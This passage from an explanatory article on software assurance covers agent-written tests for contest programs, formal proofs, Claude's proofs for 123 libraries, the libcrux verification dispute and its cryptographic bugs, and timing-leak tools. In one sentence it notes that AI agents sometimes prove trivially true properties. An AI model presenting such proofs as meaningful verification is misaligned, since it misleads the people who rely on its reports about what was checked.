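To get the right answers, Xie and colleagues ran each input through eight accepted programs and used the answer the programs agreed on. On one problem, a larger sample of accepted programs contradicted the eight, so the researchers withdrew 123 accusations.

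They also discarded 1,094 suspect programs because every input that made them fail broke the rules of the problem. For example, a problem might specify that a network contains no loops, and an agent might supply one that does. This left 906 programs. People then checked a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

The agents' tests are a good addition to the official ones but not a replacement. When rerun on programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of them. The agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random tests did about 11 percentage points worse than the official ones.

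This method is harder to apply to security code. The researchers' filter removes inputs that break the rules, so it would discard some of the most valuable tests, such as malformed keys that the program must reject. A contest problem also has hundreds of accepted solutions to compare, whereas a new cryptographic standard may have only a few implementations. Xie and colleagues have not yet extended the method to tasks that come with only a specification.

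### What a proof covers

Suppose someone repairs the door lock by making it reject any entry that doesn't have exactly four digits before it starts the comparison. To prove that the comparison is right, they show that at the start of every pass through the loop, all the digits checked so far match the stored code. This is true on the first pass, because the program hasn't checked any digits yet. If it is true on one pass and the next digit matches, it is true on the following pass too. When the loop ends, the program has checked four digits, so all four match.

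A proof tool checks each of these steps, and this covers every possible entry without running the lock. For the original lock, the tool would reject the proof because the argument fails at the end. The loop shows that every digit of the entry matched, but nothing shows that there were four digits.

The proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and that property doesn't include timing. It also covers only the proof tool's representation of the program, while the lock runs a compiled version on a physical chip. If the compiler introduces an error, the lock can open for the wrong code even though the proof is valid.

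*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes HACL*, a formally verified library that supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Researchers wrote and proved 245,000 lines in F*, a language designed for proofs. A tool then translated them into 135,000 lines of ordinary code and added 1,800 unproved lines. In nine years, the developers twice found that the specification was wrong and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unproved lines. According to Bhargavan, who helped develop the library, users also have to trust F*, the translation tool and the C compiler.

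### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal proofs have taken too much work for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

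These proofs cover much less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a program could still give wrong answers.

Memory errors are still worth ruling out, since they were the largest group of vulnerabilities in the survey by Blessing and colleagues. A short message could trigger Heartbleed, so a proof of this kind could have exposed it if the test programs had included the heartbeat code. The Keccak overflow required a piece of input nearly 4 GiB long, so a proof limited to shorter inputs would have succeeded despite the bug.

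A proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. But someone has to read the property Claude proved and decide whether it is the one that matters, because agents sometimes prove things that are trivially true. Reading a property is usually much quicker than reading the whole program.

### The libcrux dispute

A 2026 argument about libcrux, a library from the company Cryspen, shows how hard it can be to tell what someone has proved. Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

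In November 2025, Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on different computers. Some Arm processors have an instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function. For builds without it, libcrux used a substitute function that passed on its inputs incorrectly, which gave wrong hashes. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) confirms that the substitute was unverified and led to wrong shared secrets in ML-KEM and invalid signatures in ML-DSA.

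Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, admits introducing the bug, in code that never ran on the Arm machines used for testing. Ordinary known-answer tests would have caught it on an affected machine.

Symbolic Software, the consultancy behind Crucible, then examined Cryspen's code and in February 2026 submitted fixes for four more problems. One was in hpke-rs, which implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. Each message needs a different nonce, which hpke-rs calculated from a 32-bit counter. After 4,294,967,296 messages, the counter returned to 0 and the nonces began to repeat. An attacker could then recover messages or forge new ones.

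The code did check that the counter hadn't reached the standard's limit of 2^96 − 1, but a 32-bit counter can never reach that limit, so the check always passed.

When a number overflows, Rust stops the program in a debug build but silently wraps the number around in a release build. The Ethereum team treats a crash that happens only in a debug build as a typical false alarm. In this case, such a crash would have pointed to a worse problem, because the release build kept running with repeated nonces.

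A program that encrypted a thousand messages a second would take about 50 days to reach the limit, so ordinary tests could not have triggered the bug. A test that started the counter just below the limit would have triggered it within a few messages. *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in RustSec's database of flaws in Rust software, rates the bug 9.3 out of 10, although it affects only programs that encrypt a very large number of messages in one session. Cryspen's first notice, in OSV's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), listed it among other fixes as a "potential overflow in context counter".

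The other three problems were less serious or affected fewer users. In hpke-rs, a missing check could let an attacker force a predictable shared secret, but programs using hpke-rs together with libcrux were safe, according to a GCVE advisory. In libcrux, a bug reduced the number of possible Ed25519 keys from 2^256 to 2^251, which is still far too many to guess. The third problem let anyone turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one for the same message, which matters mainly to systems such as Bitcoin.

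The two companies soon fell out. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), Cryspen closed the proposed fixes, called the disclosures irresponsible, blocked Symbolic Software on GitHub, and later applied the same fixes without credit. Some outsiders took Cryspen's side. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software had attacked Cryspen for unobjectionable behaviour. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later conceded, "we did not do great with these advisories".

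In his reply of 12 February, Bhargavan argued that bugs appear mostly in the unverified code around a verified core, and that verified libraries need testing and review as much as any others. He said that libcrux was still a young pre-release library and that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code.

### Did any of the bugs reach verified code?

Symbolic Software answered with three more findings in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen. Two are mistakes in the specification that libcrux's ML-KEM proofs rely on, and the third is a false statement in a proof.

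One of the specification mistakes was in a rounding step. ML-KEM shortens some of its numbers before sending them, and the recipient expands them. To expand a 4-bit number, the program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here 8, before dividing, and then drop the fraction. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 (rounded down) and belongs in the calculation that shortens the numbers.

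| 4-bit number | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 ÷ 16 → 0 | 1,664 ÷ 16 → 104 |
| 1 | 3,337 ÷ 16 → 208 | 4,993 ÷ 16 → 312 |

The wrong formula disagrees with FIPS 203 on every input for four of the five lengths that ML-KEM uses. For the fifth, 11-bit numbers, the two formulas agree about 69% of the time, including for zero. Symbolic Software's claim that they disagree on every input is therefore too broad, but the finding still stands.

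The program that people run used the correct formula. The specification's other mistake was a missing conversion step in encryption, and the program was correct there too. An attempt to finish the proofs should have failed, because correct code doesn't match a wrong specification. Symbolic Software argues instead that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The mistakes survived because libcrux's build process accepted the relevant proofs without checking them.

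The false statement was that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as high as 4095, are never above 1. It survived for the same reason. By default, the build process skipped proofs that were slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the full check. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed that part of the code as fully verified. Bhargavan's post says that every change requires reverifying all the code, which seems inconsistent with those settings.

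A fourth mistake was in a definition used for proofs about ML-DSA. It described an instruction that multiplies *x* by *y* as multiplying *x* by itself. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026), the proof tool never reads this definition and works from separate statements that describe the multiplication correctly. The paper still concludes that the mistake makes the dependent proofs worthless. That may go too far, because the proofs could well be right about the real instruction, although they depend on statements that nobody has proved.

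Symbolic Software also found two bugs in the running ML-DSA code, both in parts whose proofs the build process didn't check. In one, the code used the wrong limit for a list of numbers in each signature. At one security level the numbers must stay below 524,092, but libcrux checked them against 1,048,380. The signature format can't hold a number above 524,288, so the check could never reject anything. Valid signatures stay below the correct limit, so tests that use them pass.

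The other bug was a missing limit on a counter in the signature. Symbolic Software warned that it could help an attacker forge signatures. RustSec's *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (2026) rates it as a way to crash the program, with no effect on the integrity of signatures. Cryspen fixed both bugs in March.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. None of the four appears to have made the running program give a wrong answer. Bhargavan's statement was therefore defensible if "verified code" means only code with a proof that a tool has checked. But the documentation would have led users to think that more of libcrux was verified in this sense than actually was, which is Kobeissi's central complaint. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code,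 where the documentation and proof checking were different from Cryspen's.

A later bug might weaken Bhargavan's position. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reports that libcrux could accept an invalid ML-DSA signature on some Intel-type processors if an attacker had created the public key. Cryspen had marked the arithmetic code for those processors for verification, but the advisory doesn't say whether that code included the faulty function or whether the function had a checked proof.

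Symbolic Software's last set of findings is mostly about basic requirements that Cryspen's code for secure web connections (TLS) didn't meet. One function rejected about 75% of valid signatures. Each signature contains two numbers, each with a 50% chance of needing an extra zero byte at the front, and the code didn't allow for that byte. Testing ten random valid signatures would almost certainly have exposed the bug. Another program, Bertie, never checked whether a website's certificate belonged to that website. Researchers had worked on proofs about how Bertie handles connections, but those proofs were about other properties.

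One of the findings looks like a mistake by Symbolic Software, which says that a hash in one mode of ML-DSA should be 256 bytes long instead of 32. FIPS 204, the ML-DSA standard, gives this length as 256 bits, which is 32 bytes.

### Checking how long a program takes

Developers use separate tools to check for timing leaks, some of which analyze the source code. Slides from the OpenSSL Conference describe a tool that Cryspen uses, in which the programmer marks data as secret. The tool then rejects code that divides secret numbers, compares them, or uses them to decide which instructions run next or to choose a location in memory. Cryspen found the KyberSlash timing leak during this kind of work. Project Eleven describes another leak caused by division in a Rust implementation of ML-DSA.

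The results of a tool that reads source code hold for the compiled program only if the compiler doesn't undo the programmer's precautions. Bhargavan explains that a compiler can add secret-dependent decisions to code carefully written to avoid them, because the result sometimes runs faster. Cryspen therefore gives no formal guarantee about the compiled program's timing. Tools such as Jasmin and Vale work closer to the processor's instructions, which avoids much of this problem, but their results still depend on each instruction behaving as expected on the chip.

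Other tools check the compiled program as it runs. With Adam Langley's ctgrind, the tester marks secret data as if it were memory the program had never filled in. The memory checker Valgrind then warns whenever that data affects which code runs or which memory location the program uses. This catches leaks that the compiler introduced, but only in code that runs during the test. The standard version also does not check division, so it would have missed KyberSlash.

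The most direct way to find timing leaks is to measure how long the program takes to run. A tool called dudect runs a program many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then checks whether the average times differ by more than chance would explain. This requires no assumptions about the compiler or the chip, but the result applies only to the machine and kinds of input tested. Small leaks also take many measurements to detect. If run times normally vary by about 100 nanoseconds, clearly detecting a one-nanosecond difference between the averages takes roughly 400,000 runs with each kind of input.

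Preventing timing leaks can introduce ordinary bugs. libcrux has a function for Arm processors that selects one of two values without branching on secret data. It used hand-written processor instructions to check whether an 8-bit number was zero. According to OSV's *Potentially Incorrect Output of Constant-Time Swap/Select on Aarch64* (2026), the instruction compared 32 bits, and the other 24 could contain anything, so the function could select the wrong value. A test of the output can catch this mistake only if those 24 bits are not all zero when the test runs.
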